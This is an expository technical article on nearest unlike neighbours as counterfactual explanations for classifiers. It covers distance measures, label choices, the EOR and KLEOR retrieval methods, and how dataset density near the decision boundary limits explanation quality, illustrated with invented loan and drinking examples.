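# Nearest unlike neighbours as counterfactual explanations and their dependence on dataset coverage

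## What a nearest unlike neighbour is

A nearest unlike neighbour is the record in a dataset that most resembles a given case but belongs to a different class. Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable. People who work in it use these records as explanations, showing the person affected a real case much like their own that had a different outcome.

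*Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) introduces the idea with an imaginary phone app that predicts whether its user is over the alcohol limit for driving. A man of 80 kg has drunk 6 units in one hour on an empty stomach, and the app predicts that he is over the limit. The app could support this with the record of a similar drinker who was also over the limit. That would be fair evidence, but it gives the man nothing to act on. The app could instead show him a drinker of the same weight and sex who also drank 6 units on an empty stomach, but took an hour and a half and was under the limit. He would then learn that time matters, and that waiting half an hour might be enough.

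Keane and Smyth set a less helpful record beside it:

| Feature | The man | Helpful record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Drinking time | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Sex | Male | Male | Female |
| Stomach | Empty | Empty | Full |
| Units | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Alcohol level | Over | Under | Under |

The woman in the last column differs from him in four features. Hers is also a real record, but he cannot tell from it whether the time, the meal or her sex kept her under the limit (the extra half unit presumably did not). A search for the nearest unlike neighbour will not return her record if the dataset contains the helpful one, but it may well do so otherwise. The quality of the explanation therefore depends on which records are near the person asking.

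A classifier is a model that assigns a list of feature values to a class, such as "over" or "under". If every feature is an axis, each record is a point in a feature space, and the decision boundary is the surface in that space where the classifier's output changes from one class to another. The query is the case whose classification needs explaining. The stored records, often the same ones that trained the classifier, form the case base, a term from case-based reasoning, the practice of handling a new problem by retrieving similar old ones. Keane and Smyth envisage an opaque model that makes the prediction and a case-based system that looks up a record to explain it.

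A query's nearest unlike neighbour, or NUN, is the closest record from any other class, while its nearest like neighbour is the closest record from its own class. The term is older than its use in explanation, and *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (Smyth and Keane, 2021) cites Dasarathy (1994) for it. *Even if Explanations* (2023) notes that some older papers use "nearest miss" instead.

The slower drinker's record can serve as a counterfactual explanation for the man at the party, which is a statement of how the input would have to differ for the model to give another output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who learns that a bank refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have offered it at £45,000. Their template names the variables that change, gives the new values and holds everything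 else constant. To fill in this template from a NUN, one only has to list the features on which it and the query differ. But the resulting statement covers all those differences together, so the woman's record doesn't show whether fewer than four changes would have been enough.

A counterfactual statement describes what the model would output if the listed features changed and the others stayed the same. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025), in *counterfactuals*, a paper on the software package of that name, point out that a real rise in income tends to come with a new position and more experience, and so with a higher age. A neighbour therefore cannot settle the causal question of what would happen to an applicant who actually changed the listed features.

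In symbols, write X for the case base, q for the query and d for a measure of distance. Then

NUN(q) = arg min d(q, x), over all x in X with class(x) ≠ class(q)

where "arg min" means the x that makes the distance smallest. Wiratunga, Wijekoon and colleagues (2021), in *DisCERN*, give the definition in essentially this form. To compute it, one discards every record of the query's class, measures the distance from the query to each record that remains, and keeps the closest.

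Two records can tie for closest, especially when the features are categories, and a program that shows only one of them chooses arbitrarily. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) avoids this in a related setting, where distance is the number of features that differ and the search covers every possible point, by joining all the closest points with a different prediction into a single explanation with "or".

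### Which label has to differ

In the formula, "class" can mean the recorded outcome or the one the model predicts. The two differ for some records, either because the model got the case wrong or because someone entered the outcome incorrectly. Researchers have resolved this ambiguity in different ways.

Keane and Smyth compare the classes recorded in the dataset. So do Wiratunga and colleagues, who assume for convenience that the model has predicted correctly, so that the recorded and predicted classes agree. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019), in *The What-If Tool*, describe an open-source program for probing models that compares predictions instead. For a refused loan applicant, it finds the most similar person to whom the model would give a loan. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) likewise defines the NUN as the closest training point with a different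 prediction. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, present an algorithm that retrieves a NUN and then adapts it. They require the neighbour's prediction to differ from the query's and to match the neighbour's label in the dataset.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A model approves every loan application with an income of £40,000 or more. The query is an applicant with an income of £38,000, whom the model refuses. A clerk has entered two of the three stored outcomes wrongly.

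| Record | Income | Outcome on file | Model's prediction | Distance from query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £37,000 | Approved (clerk's error) | Refused | £1,000 |
| 2 | £40,000 | Refused (clerk's error) | Approved | £2,000 |
| 3 | £42,000 | Approved | Approved | £4,000 |

If the outcome on file has to differ, the NUN is record 1, which gives the absurd explanation that the applicant would have got the loan with £1,000 less. The model would still have refused them. If the prediction has to differ, the NUN is record 2, which lies across the decision boundary. An income of £40,000 would have changed the model's output, but the bank cannot present the record as a similar person who got the loan, because its file shows a refusal. The stricter rule of Brughmans and colleagues excludes both records and returns record 3.

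*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses a hybrid, comparing the neighbour's recorded outcome with the query's predicted class. The hybrid would return record 1 here. This approach can handle new queries, which have a prediction but no recorded outcome.

A nearest unlike neighbour used to explain a model seems to need, at minimum, a different prediction from the query, because a record that the model puts in the query's own class is not a counterfactual. Comparing recorded outcomes instead is a tolerable shortcut when the model is accurate and the labels are clean. Brughmans and colleagues also require that the model classify the neighbour correctly. They argue that such a neighbour lies in a region where the model's predictions are better justified, so another model trained on the same data would more probably agree about it. Every record that passes this stricter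 test also passes the test on predictions alone, so the stricter test can never return a closer neighbour and will sometimes return a much more distant one.

### Distance and scale

The formula also doesn't specify the distance function d. Wiratunga and colleagues use Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. Wilson and Martinez described two problems with it in *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions* (1997), and both affect tables of personal data. First, categories have no natural order, so if six colours are coded as the numbers 1 to 6, the differences between the codes mean nothing. Second, a feature with a wide range outweighs the others, so if one feature runs from 1 to 1,000 and another from 1 to 10, the first determines nearly all of the distance.

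Brughmans and colleagues deal with both problems by measuring each feature F separately. For two values a and b,

- d(a, b) = 0 if F is categorical and a = b
- d(a, b) = 1 if F is categorical and a ≠ b
- d(a, b) = |a − b| / range(F) if F is numerical

where the range is the largest value in the data minus the smallest. They then add up the results over all features. The per-feature rule comes from Wilson and Martinez, who squared the terms and took a root where Brughmans and colleagues simply sum. Dandl and colleagues note that the simple sum is the Gower distance, a standard measure for mixed data, without its final division by the number of features. That division makes no difference to which neighbour comes first.

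Suppose a 40-year-old applicant with an income of £30,000 and a rented home has been refused a loan. The case base holds five earlier applicants, and the model classifies all of them correctly, so the label conditions agree.

| Applicant | Age | Income | Home | Outcome | Distance | Distance if Eve earns £50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 41 | £42,000 | Rents | Approved | 0.175 | 0.425 |
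| Ben | 52 | £31,000 | Rents | Approved | 0.313 | 0.333 |
| Cara | 25 | £33,000 | Owns | Approved | 1.413 | 1.475 |
| Dev | 39 | £20,000 | Rents | Refused | 0.150 | 0.358 |
| Eve | 65 | £100,000 | Owns | Approved | 2.500 | 2.292 |

Ages span 40 years and incomes span £80,000. Ann's distance is therefore 1/40 for age plus 12,000/80,000 for income plus 0 for housing, or 0.175. Ben's is 12/40 plus 1,000/80,000, or about 0.313. Dev is nearer than either, but the bank refused him too, so he is the nearest like neighbour. Ann is the NUN, and the applicant learns that somebody a year older who earns £12,000 more got the loan. Cara's income is close to the applicant's, but she is too far away to be the NUN because she owns her home, and a mismatch in one category adds as much distance as the whole age gap between the youngest and oldest people in the table.

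If Eve's income is £50,000 instead of £100,000, the income range shrinks to £30,000, so every income difference counts for more and Ben replaces Ann as the nearest unlike neighbour. The applicant is now told that somebody twelve years older with £1,000 more income got the loan, which nobody can act on this year. Only Eve's income has changed, and she is not the nearest unlike neighbour in either case.

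Dividing by the standard deviation, as the What-If Tool does for numerical features, causes the same reversal in this table. Wachter and colleagues prefer the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the values' distances from the feature's median. The MAD is £9,000 for income, whichever salary Eve has, and 11 years for age. Ben is then nearer in both cases, at a distance of about 1.20 against Ann's 1.42. The result no longer depends on Eve's salary, which is the reason for using the MAD, but this hardly shows that Ben is the better explanation.

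The way the feature differences are combined also matters. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reviews the usual options, known as norms. The L0 norm counts the features that differ, the L1 norm adds up the sizes of the differences, and another norm takes only the largest difference. Ann and Ben tie under the L0 norm, with two differences each. Wexler and colleagues made L1 the default in the What-If Tool because people without technical training find it more intuitive, and offered the Euclidean norm (L2) because early users asked for it. Wilson and Martinez argue that no distance function can be best for every problem. "Nearest" always means nearest by a chosen distance function, so an explanation that doesn't state the function is incomplete.

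### Building a counterfactual instead of finding one

An explainer need not look for a record at all. Wachter and colleagues compute a new point x′ by optimisation:

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(q, x′)

Here f is the trained model, which stays fixed, and y′ is the desired output. The first term, weighted by λ, penalises the gap between f(x′) and y′, and the second penalises distance from the query. In practice they solve for x′ with a given λ, raise λ, and repeat until the output is close enough to y′. Because this search can get stuck at a local optimum, they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. For d they suggest the sum of the feature differences, each divided by its MAD.

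Retrieval and optimisation have much the same goal, which is to find a point close to the query with a different prediction. Retrieval is limited to the stored records, while optimisation can use any point in the feature space. Since the stored records are also points in that space, the closest point with a different prediction is never farther from the query than the closest such record. Optimisation therefore has an advantage on distance, provided that the search works.

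Computed counterfactuals can be unrealistic, as an experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then computed what would have given each student an average prediction. Race in this dataset is either 0 or 1, but the method proposed values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When the researchers restricted race to 0 or 1 and used plain squared distance, one student's grade average went from 3.7 to −1.6 in the counterfactual, and another's went from 2.7 to 8.4. The cause was again scale. Grade averages cover a much smaller range than exam scores, so even large changes to them, relative to that range, added little to the distance. After the researchers divided each squared difference by the feature's standard deviation, the two counterfactual averages were 3.5 and 2.9.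 With the MAD-weighted sum, only the exam scores changed.

A retrieved neighbour could not have had a grade average of −1.6 unless somebody had put one in the data. Smyth and Keane build their terminology on this difference. A native counterfactual is an unaltered record from the dataset, and a synthetic counterfactual is one that an algorithm constructs. If a synthetic counterfactual takes every feature value from real records, it is endogenous. If it may contain values from elsewhere, for instance by interpolating between two records, it is exogenous. Their example of the exogenous kind is advice that a house would fetch a higher price if it had 2.32 bedrooms. (Usage varies a little: *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (2024) counts plain retrieval among the endogenous methods.)

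In the drinking example, an algorithm might take the man's record and insert the woman's three hours. Both sets of values are real, so the result is endogenous, though perhaps nobody in the dataset drank 6 units in three hours on an empty stomach at his weight. An exogenous method might instead propose 1.27 hours.

### Good counterfactuals and two kinds of coverage

Researchers compare counterfactuals on properties such as proximity and sparsity. Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the query under the chosen distance measure. Sparsity is how few features differ between them, as counted by the L0 norm. The two usually go together, but Brughmans and colleagues observe that advice to earn $200 more is as sparse as advice to earn $10,000 more, even though the two are clearly not equally good.

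Plausibility is how well the counterfactual fits the distribution of real data. A suggestion to wait until one is 140 years old is implausible. Plausibility is harder to measure than the other two, so researchers rely on proxies. Dandl and colleagues use the distance from the counterfactual to the closest training records. Brughmans and colleagues train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs records, and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign that the counterfactual is unlike the data.

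Smyth and Keane call native counterfactuals plausible by definition. That is a fair description of the record itself, apart from data-entry errors, but the query may still be unable to change to resemble it. In the drinking example, the man at the party cannot become the woman, even though she is a plausible person.

Smyth and Keane add that not every NUN makes a good counterfactual, since even the nearest one may be far from the query or differ from it in too many features. Keane and Smyth count a counterfactual as good only if it differs from the query in at most two features. They base this rule on psychological experiments in which people learning unfamiliar categories preferred items that differed in a single feature. They acknowledge that the rule needs more testing with users, so it is best read as a working convention. For numerical features, they also allow a tolerance, so that two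 values within, say, 1% of each other count as equal.

"Coverage" has two meanings here. Brughmans and colleagues use it for the share of queries for which a method returns any instance that the model puts in another class, which may be called validity coverage. For retrieval it is almost trivially 100%, because one eligible record on the other side of the boundary is enough for every query, however distant that record is. It drops only when a method rejects candidates. *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2025), for example, keeps only neighbours that the classifier labels with a confidence above a set threshold, and returns no result if none qualifies.

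Keane and Smyth mean something more demanding, explanatory coverage, which counts a query only if a good counterfactual exists for it:

explanatory coverage = (number of cases in X for which another case in X is a good counterfactual) / (number of cases in X)

Each of the five loan applicants, taken in turn as the query, has a NUN, so validity coverage is 100%. Dev, the only refused applicant, differs from Ann and from Ben only in age and income, so Ann, Ben and Dev each have a good counterfactual. Cara and Eve have none, because they differ from Dev in all three features. Explanatory coverage is therefore 60%.

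Even that figure makes the method look better than it is, because cases with only three features can easily differ in no more than two. Good native counterfactuals are rare in most of the datasets that Keane and Smyth examined. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), a NUN typically stays within the distribution of real data, but when a query has few or no close NUNs, the user gets a poor explanation or none.

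## Early use in classification and case-based explanation, 1994 to 2009

Machine-learning researchers first used nearest unlike neighbours to save computing time. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new case the class of the most similar stored record, or the majority class among the k most similar, so it has to keep its records and search them for every prediction. Dasarathy (1994), in *Minimal consistent set (MCS) identification for optimal nearest neighbor decision systems design*, used each record's nearest unlike neighbour to try to find how few records such a classifier needs. Marchiori (2010), in *Class Conditional Nearest Neighbor for Large Margin Instance Selection*, notes that other fields had already used the underlying idea for decades, for example to detect border points in geology.

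Dasarathy wanted a consistent subset, a selection of records that still classifies every original record correctly. Zhang and Sun (2002), in *Optimal reference subset selection for nearest neighbor classification by tabu search*, explain his procedure. A record will get the right class if the subset contains a record of its own class that is closer to it than its NUN. For each record, the procedure counts the records of the same class, including itself, that are closer to it than to their own NUNs. It adds the record with the highest count to the subset, removes the records that made up that count from all the counts, and repeats until there are none left to count.

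Six invented drinkers, alike in everything except how much they drank, show the first round:

| Units drunk | Alcohol level | Distance to NUN | Votes received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | Under | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | Under | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | Over | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | Over | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | Over | 5 | 2 |

The drinker with 4 units gets votes from everyone under the limit, and the drinker with 5 units gets votes from everyone over it. The classifier can keep these two cases and delete the other four, because each deleted case is still closer to the kept case on its own side of the limit.

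In larger datasets, some NUNs are among the deleted records, so the distances to the remaining NUNs tend to grow. The algorithm then runs again to check whether even fewer records are enough. On the Iris data, a standard set of measurements of 150 flowers from three species, the algorithm kept 15 flowers. Dasarathy believed this was the minimum but had no proof, and other researchers later found consistent subsets of 12 and then 11 flowers. Zhang and Sun reached 11 many times with a different search method.

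Dasarathy found that accuracy on new data suffered little. Zhang and Sun's results are less favourable. When they split the Iris flowers into 75 for training and 75 for testing, his algorithm kept 9 and got 12% of the test flowers wrong, against 4% for a classifier with all the data. (The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the 4% comes from training and test flowers together.)

Deleting records can also make explanations worse. Removing a record can never bring anyone's nearest unlike neighbour closer, and it sometimes leaves that neighbour farther away. A case base thinned for efficiency may therefore classify almost as well as before but provide worse counterfactuals.

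Dasarathy (1995), in *Nearest unlike neighbor (NUN)*, put the same neighbour to another use, as the basis for a measure of confidence in a classifier's decision. The user sets a threshold and compares the measure with it to judge whether the decision is acceptable. Marchiori works with a related quantity, the hypothesis margin, which for a nearest-neighbour classifier is

margin(q) = d(q, NUN) − d(q, nearest like neighbour)

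In the loan example, Ann, who got the loan, is at a distance of 0.175 from the refused applicant, and Dev, who did not, is at 0.150. The margin is only 0.025, so a nearest-neighbour classifier came close to approving the loan. If Ann's record were missing, Ben would be the NUN and the margin would rise to about 0.163. The refusal would then look much safer, although nothing about the applicant had changed. Confidence measured in this way therefore depends on the dataset's coverage, as the explanation does. A very close NUN makes a helpful counterfactual, but it also lowers confidence because it suggests that the decision was borderline.

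### Explaining with a case nearer the boundary

Case-based reasoning seems well suited to explanation, since the system already has similar cases to show. Yet Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, remarked that few people had studied this benefit. The obvious method was to show the nearest like neighbour. In 2004 Dónal Doyle, of Trinity College Dublin, and several colleagues proposed explanation-oriented retrieval (EOR) instead, arguing that the most similar case is often not the most convincing one.

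If a system tells a man who drank 8 units of alcohol that he is over the limit, a record of a similar person who was over after 9 units does little to persuade him. A record of someone who was over after only 6 units is much stronger evidence, because the man has more reason to be over than that person had. Doyle calls this an a fortiori argument in *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*. Such a case has the same class as the query but lies nearer the decision boundary. Researchers now call it a semi-factual, as in "even if you had drunk only 6 units, you would have been over."

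Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, give the formula by which EOR scores a stored case x as an explanation for a query q:

utility(x, q) = 0 if class(x) ≠ class(q); otherwise Σ wₐ · uₐ(x, q) / Σ wₐ

The sums run over the features, wₐ is the weight of feature a, and uₐ is a function that a domain expert has to define for that feature and the predicted class. For units drunk and a prediction of "over", uₐ is low if x drank more than the query and high if x drank less, declining slowly in the second case as the gap widens. For a prediction of "under", it is higher for people who drank more. Any case of the other class scores zero, so EOR neither shows a nearest unlike neighbour nor uses one in its search.

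In a small test, an expert preferred the EOR case to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the other, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query. The method takes a lot of preparation because an expert may have to supply m × n functions for m features and n classes, or ten for a drinking dataset with five features and two classes. The functions also need adjusting to each domain. For bronchiolitis, a viral infection of young children, medical experts wanted the function for a child's age to fall off more steeply than the one for alcohol. Doyle built a decision-support system for the disease, and staff at the Kern Medical Center in California used and evaluated it during a bronchiolitis season.

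### Using the unlike neighbour to find the boundary

Cummins and Bridge, at University College Cork, wanted the same kind of explanation without the hand-made functions. *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval* (2005) introduced their method, KLEOR, which needs only the classifier's existing similarity measure. The class boundary must lie somewhere between the query and a case of another class, so the NUN, which they call the nearest miss, shows roughly where it is. KLEOR then looks towards the boundary for a case of the same class as the query.

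The simplest of its three variants, Sim-Miss, returns the case of the query's class most similar to the nearest miss. Suppose the query is again the man with 8 units, and the case base holds people with 6, 9 and 9.2 units who were over the limit and people with 3 and 5 units who were under it. The nearest miss is the person with 5 units. The over-the-limit case most similar to that one is the person with 6 units, so Sim-Miss returns that case as the semi-factual.

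Sim-Miss can go wrong when a class occupies separate regions. For example, a model might label people healthy or ill by body temperature. If the query is a patient at 39.5 °C, the nearest miss is a healthy person at 36.5 °C. A feverish patient at 38.5 °C would be a sensible semi-factual, but Sim-Miss instead returns a hypothermic patient at 34.9 °C, who is also ill and is closer to the healthy person. The second variant, Global-Sim, also requires the explanation case to be more similar to the query than the nearest miss is. This excludes the hypothermic patient, who is 4.6 degrees from the query, because the healthy person is 3 degrees away.

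A case can be similar to the query overall and still match it poorly on individual features. The third variant, Attr-Sim, therefore counts the features on which a case is more similar to the query than the nearest miss is, and returns the same-class case with the highest count. If several cases tie, it returns the one most similar to the nearest miss. A numerical feature counts if the case's value is closer to the query's than the miss's value is, so the case's value can lie on either side of the query's. Cummins and Bridge say, not quite correctly, that it lies between the query's value and the miss's.

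All three variants assume that the nearest miss is across the boundary, which may be false when the classifier takes a vote among several neighbours. Suppose the case base also included a man who drank 8.3 units but was under the limit. The query's three nearest neighbours would be at 8.3, 9 and 9.2 units, and the classifier would still predict "over" by two votes to one. But the nearest miss would be the man with 8.3 units, who drank more than the query. Sim-Miss would then return the person with 9 units, the unconvincing explanation that the method was meant to avoid.

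Cummins and Bridge considered classifying by a single neighbour, which can reduce accuracy, and deleting records that disagree with most of their neighbours, which can remove correct but unusual cases. They settled on a corrected nearest miss, "the nearest miss that lies over the boundary". To find it, they take the unlike cases that are less similar to the query's nearest like neighbour than the query is, and choose the one most similar to the query. In the example, the nearest like neighbour has 9 units and the query is 1 unit away. The man with 8.3 units is only 0.7 away from that neighbour, so he does not qualify, and the person with 5 units becomes the corrected miss.

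The rule that a neighbour's prediction must differ from the query's would also have excluded the man with 8.3 units, because the classifier predicts that he was over the limit, whatever his breath test showed.

### How often KLEOR found a case, and whether people liked it

Cummins and Bridge tested the methods on data collected in Dublin pubs one evening in February 2005. The dataset recorded the weight, sex, drinking time, units and last meal of 127 people, and whether a breathalyser put each of them over or under the limit. They stored 85 cases and used the other 42 as queries, and did this for 100 different splits, making 4,200 queries in all. When a method found no suitable case, it used the nearest like neighbour instead.

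EOR had to fall back for 5% of queries, Sim-Miss for 20%, Attr-Sim for 24% and Global-Sim for 41%. Global-Sim fell back most often because its condition applies to overall similarity, whereas Attr-Sim can accept a case with only one feature in the right range.

This is an early measurement of thin coverage. With 85 records and five features, the strictest variant found no case in its search region for two in every five queries. The figures concern semi-factuals, so they don't show how often a good counterfactual was missing. The researchers also tried only one size of case base, so the figures don't show how quickly more data would have helped. The 20% for Sim-Miss is also hard to interpret. By its published definition, the method accepts any stored case of the query's class once there is a corrected miss, so it should fail only when there is no such miss. Either that happened surprisingly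 often or the program applied some further condition.

The second experiment asked which explanations convinced people. Thirty staff and students from the researchers' own department each saw six queries that the classifier had predicted correctly. With each query came two different explanation cases from two of the four methods, and the participants chose the more convincing one. Fallback cases were left out. Each pair of methods met 30 times, which makes 180 comparisons:

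| Methods compared | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-Miss and EOR | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Attr-Sim and EOR | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Global-Sim and EOR | 21 | 6 | 3 |
| Attr-Sim and Global-Sim | 21 | 7 | 2 |
| Sim-Miss and Global-Sim | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Sim-Miss and Attr-Sim | 14 | 14 | 2 |

The margin of 27 to 2 is far too large to put down to chance, and familiarity with the theory doesn't explain it, since Sim-Miss won 13 to 1 among the 14 participants who knew nothing of the research. It is less certain whether the result applies to EOR in general. Cummins and Bridge were surprised by it, and they acknowledge that their hand-made functions may have been wrong for this dataset. But better functions would have taken even more work, which is a fair argument for KLEOR.

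The experiment measured how convincing the cases were, but a case can also convince people of a wrong prediction. KLEOR is also especially likely to pick a record with an error in it, because it chooses the eligible case nearest the boundary and mislabelled records tend to sit at the edges of their class. Cummins and Bridge add that an explanation that hides a close vote is arguably misleading. One remedy they suggest is to show a case for each competing outcome, which would include an unlike case. Their participants never saw one, and only later studies tested counterexamples on people.

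### Cases for black-box models

KLEOR explains a case-based classifier, whereas Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, wanted to explain models such as neural networks, whose workings users cannot follow. A feature may matter greatly for some queries and not at all for others, so they measured each feature's importance near the query and used the result to choose a case.

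Their program makes many artificial variants of the query, each with one feature altered, and gets the black box's prediction for each. It then fits a linear model to these predictions, giving more weight to variants closer to the query. The coefficients approximate how strongly, and in which direction, the black box's output responds to each feature near the query. Finally, it searches the original training data for the query's nearest neighbour, weighting each feature by the size of its coefficient. The user therefore sees a real record that is similar to the query in the features that matter for this prediction.

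They tried it on a neural network that predicts blood alcohol. One query and the case retrieved for it were:

| Feature | Query | Retrieved case |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 79 kg | 70 kg |
| Drinking time | 200 minutes | 270 minutes |
| Sex | Male | Male |
| Meal | Lunch | Lunch |
| Units | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| Blood alcohol | 26 (predicted) | 21 |

The program generated a short text explaining to the user that the longer drinking time and the smaller amount each lowered the other man's level. The text left out the difference in weight, which had little effect on the output here. For another query, about a man who had drunk nothing, the program listed the amount as the only important feature. This is correct because weight and sex have no effect on an alcohol level of zero. Nugent and Cunningham judged these explanations convincing but did not test them on users.

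The system predicts a number rather than a class, so it has no unlike neighbours. Nugent and Cunningham planned to extend it to classification with logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a class and would also supply a measure of confidence. Their 2009 journal article with Doyle presents a framework of this kind alongside EOR. The bronchiolitis system in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System* (2006) had already combined several of these elements. It gives doctors a supporting case, a text on the case's relevant features and an estimate of the system's confidence.

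### Whether this was counterfactual explanation

The 2009 article shares its title with a December 2004 technical report, which contains the best evidence that the Dublin group had the idea of counterfactual cases early. In the report, *Gaining Insight through Case-Based Explanation*, Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham (2004) write that users can learn from similar cases with different outcomes. They reason that the difference in outcome must be due to the features that don't match, unless the data are noisy. The man at the party uses essentially the same reasoning when he learns from the slower drinker that time matters.

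Keane and Smyth give the group less credit. They found few papers in case-based reasoning that seriously considered NUNs as explanations, and they describe three from Dublin, dated 2003, 2005 and 2009, as treating NUNs "more as confidence indicators" near decision boundaries. That description would fit Dasarathy's 1995 paper well, but it doesn't fit the 2005 paper, in which Nugent and Cunningham use no unlike neighbour and leave confidence for future work. It also understates the role of the different outcome in the 2004 report, which is to give insight.

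Brughmans and colleagues call the work of Nugent and his co-authors a forerunner of counterfactual explanation, but distinguish the two. They argue that case-based explanations present actual past cases, while counterfactuals state what would have to change in the present one. This distinction is weak, because the differences between the query and an unlike case already amount to such a change, though not always the smallest one.

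They also report that a survey credits Martens and Provost with the first formal method for counterfactual explanations, called SEDC. Its version for tabular data replaces a query's feature values with the mean or most common value of each feature and retrieves no case, so SEDC isn't a candidate for the first case-based approach.

The claim that Nugent and his colleagues were first is therefore sound for the idea, which they had put in writing by the end of 2004, but weaker for the method. Their 2005 system retrieves the most relevant similar case, whatever its outcome, and EOR excludes cases from the other class. KLEOR looks for a nearest unlike neighbour and checks that it is on the right side of the boundary, but then shows the user a different case.

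## How the distance to the neighbour depends on data near the boundary

A nearest unlike neighbour may be far from the query because the decision boundary is far away, so that every possible counterfactual is too, or because the boundary is close but no record lies just beyond it. More data can bring the neighbour closer only in the second case.

Write D(q) for the distance from the query to the boundary, the least distance at which the model's output changes. If the NUN must have a different prediction from the query, as in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance*, it lies across the boundary and cannot be closer than D(q). So

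d(q, NUN) = D(q) + excess, where excess ≥ 0

The model approves every loan application with an income of £40,000 or more, so the applicant with £38,000 is £2,000 from the boundary. If the nearest approved record is at £42,000, the distance to it is £4,000, of which £2,000 is unavoidable and £2,000 is excess. This split fails if the neighbour is chosen by its recorded outcome rather than the model's prediction, as in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, because a mislabelled record, like the one at £37,000, can be closer to the applicant than the boundary is.

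D(q) has a definite value even for an opaque model, though it can be hard to compute. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) shows how to compute it for a common type of neural network by turning the network into a set of constraints. The method looks for a counterfactual within a very small distance of the query, widens the search until it finds one, and then narrows down the smallest distance that works. Subtracting that distance from the distance to the neighbour would give the excess for a real query.

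### The expected excess

In a simple model of how the excess depends on the amount of data, all d features are numerical and run from 0 to 1, distance is Euclidean, and the boundary is flat. The query q lies on the boundary, so D(q) is zero and the whole distance to the neighbour is excess. Records of the other class lie at random beyond the boundary, with a uniform density of λ per unit volume.

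A ball of radius r around the query has volume V_d·r^d, where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 (π in two dimensions, about 2.55 in ten). Half of the ball lies beyond the boundary, so it contains λV_d·r^d/2 unlike records on average. When points lie at random, the chance that a region contains none is e to the power of minus the average number. *Distance statistics in random media* (2015) takes the same step for a full circle. Hence

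P(the NUN is farther than r) = exp(−λV_d·r^d/2)

The mean of a distance is the integral of this probability over all r from zero upwards, which gives

expected excess = Γ(1 + 1/d) · (2/(λV_d))^(1/d)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Its value here is always between 0.88 and 1, so it has little effect on the result. *The Mean Distance to the n-th Neighbour in a Uniform Distribution* (Bhattacharyya and Chakrabarti, 2003) derives the formula for a point with neighbours on every side. Halving the density in the large-sample version of that formula gives the one above.

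With λ = 1000, meaning a thousand unlike records if their region has a volume of 1, the results are:

| Features (d) | Expected excess | The same excess spread evenly over the features | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% of the range | 2 times as much |
| 2 | 0.022 | 1.6% of each range | 4 times |
| 3 | 0.070 | 4% of each range | 8 times |
| 5 | 0.19 | 8.5% of each range | 32 times |
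| 10 | 0.47 | 15% of each range | 1,024 times |

If incomes span £80,000, a difference of 15% is £12,000, and with ten features the neighbour also differs by about 15% of the range on the other nine. These differences are for a query on the boundary itself, where an infinitesimal change would be enough to change the predicted class.

The last column follows from the exponent 1/d, since λ must rise by a factor of 2^d to halve the excess. With two features, a lender needs four times as many records, which it can realistically collect. With ten features, it would need about a million unlike records to reduce the excess from 0.47 to 0.23, and about 15 quadrillion to reach the 0.022 that a thousand give with two features.

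The figure for ten features is also optimistic, because its derivation assumes that records fill the whole half-ball. A query near the edge of the data has fewer records around it. At a corner of a ten-dimensional cube, only 1/1,024 of the ball lies inside the cube, and the expected excess rises to about 0.87.

Under the same assumptions, a query set back from the boundary has a smaller expected excess than one on it. Let p be the point of the boundary closest to the query. By the triangle inequality, any record beyond the boundary and within a distance e of p is at most D(q) + e from the query. If such a record exists, the excess is therefore at most e. Some records farther than e from p are also within D(q) + e of the query. In two dimensions with λ = 1000, a query 0.5 from the boundary has an expected excess of about 0.007, a third of the 0.022 for a query on the boundary. Its neighbour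 is still about 0.507 away, but more data could shorten that distance by only about 0.007.

Bhattacharyya and Chakrabarti's formula also covers the second, third and later neighbours. In two dimensions, the tenth unlike neighbour of a query on the boundary is on average 3.5 times as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, it is only about 1.3 times as far away. With many features, the nearest unlike neighbour is therefore only slightly closer than the next few, so a system can skip an unsuitable neighbour and use the next one without adding much distance.

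### Why total size is the wrong measure

The formula uses the density of the other class just beyond the boundary, and a dataset can grow without increasing that density. For example, a lender's past applicants might all have earned either less than £30,000 or more than £45,000, while its model approves anyone earning above £35,000. For an applicant earning £30,000, the boundary is £5,000 away, but the nearest approved record is more than £15,000 away. Another million applicants from the same two groups would not bring it within £15,000.

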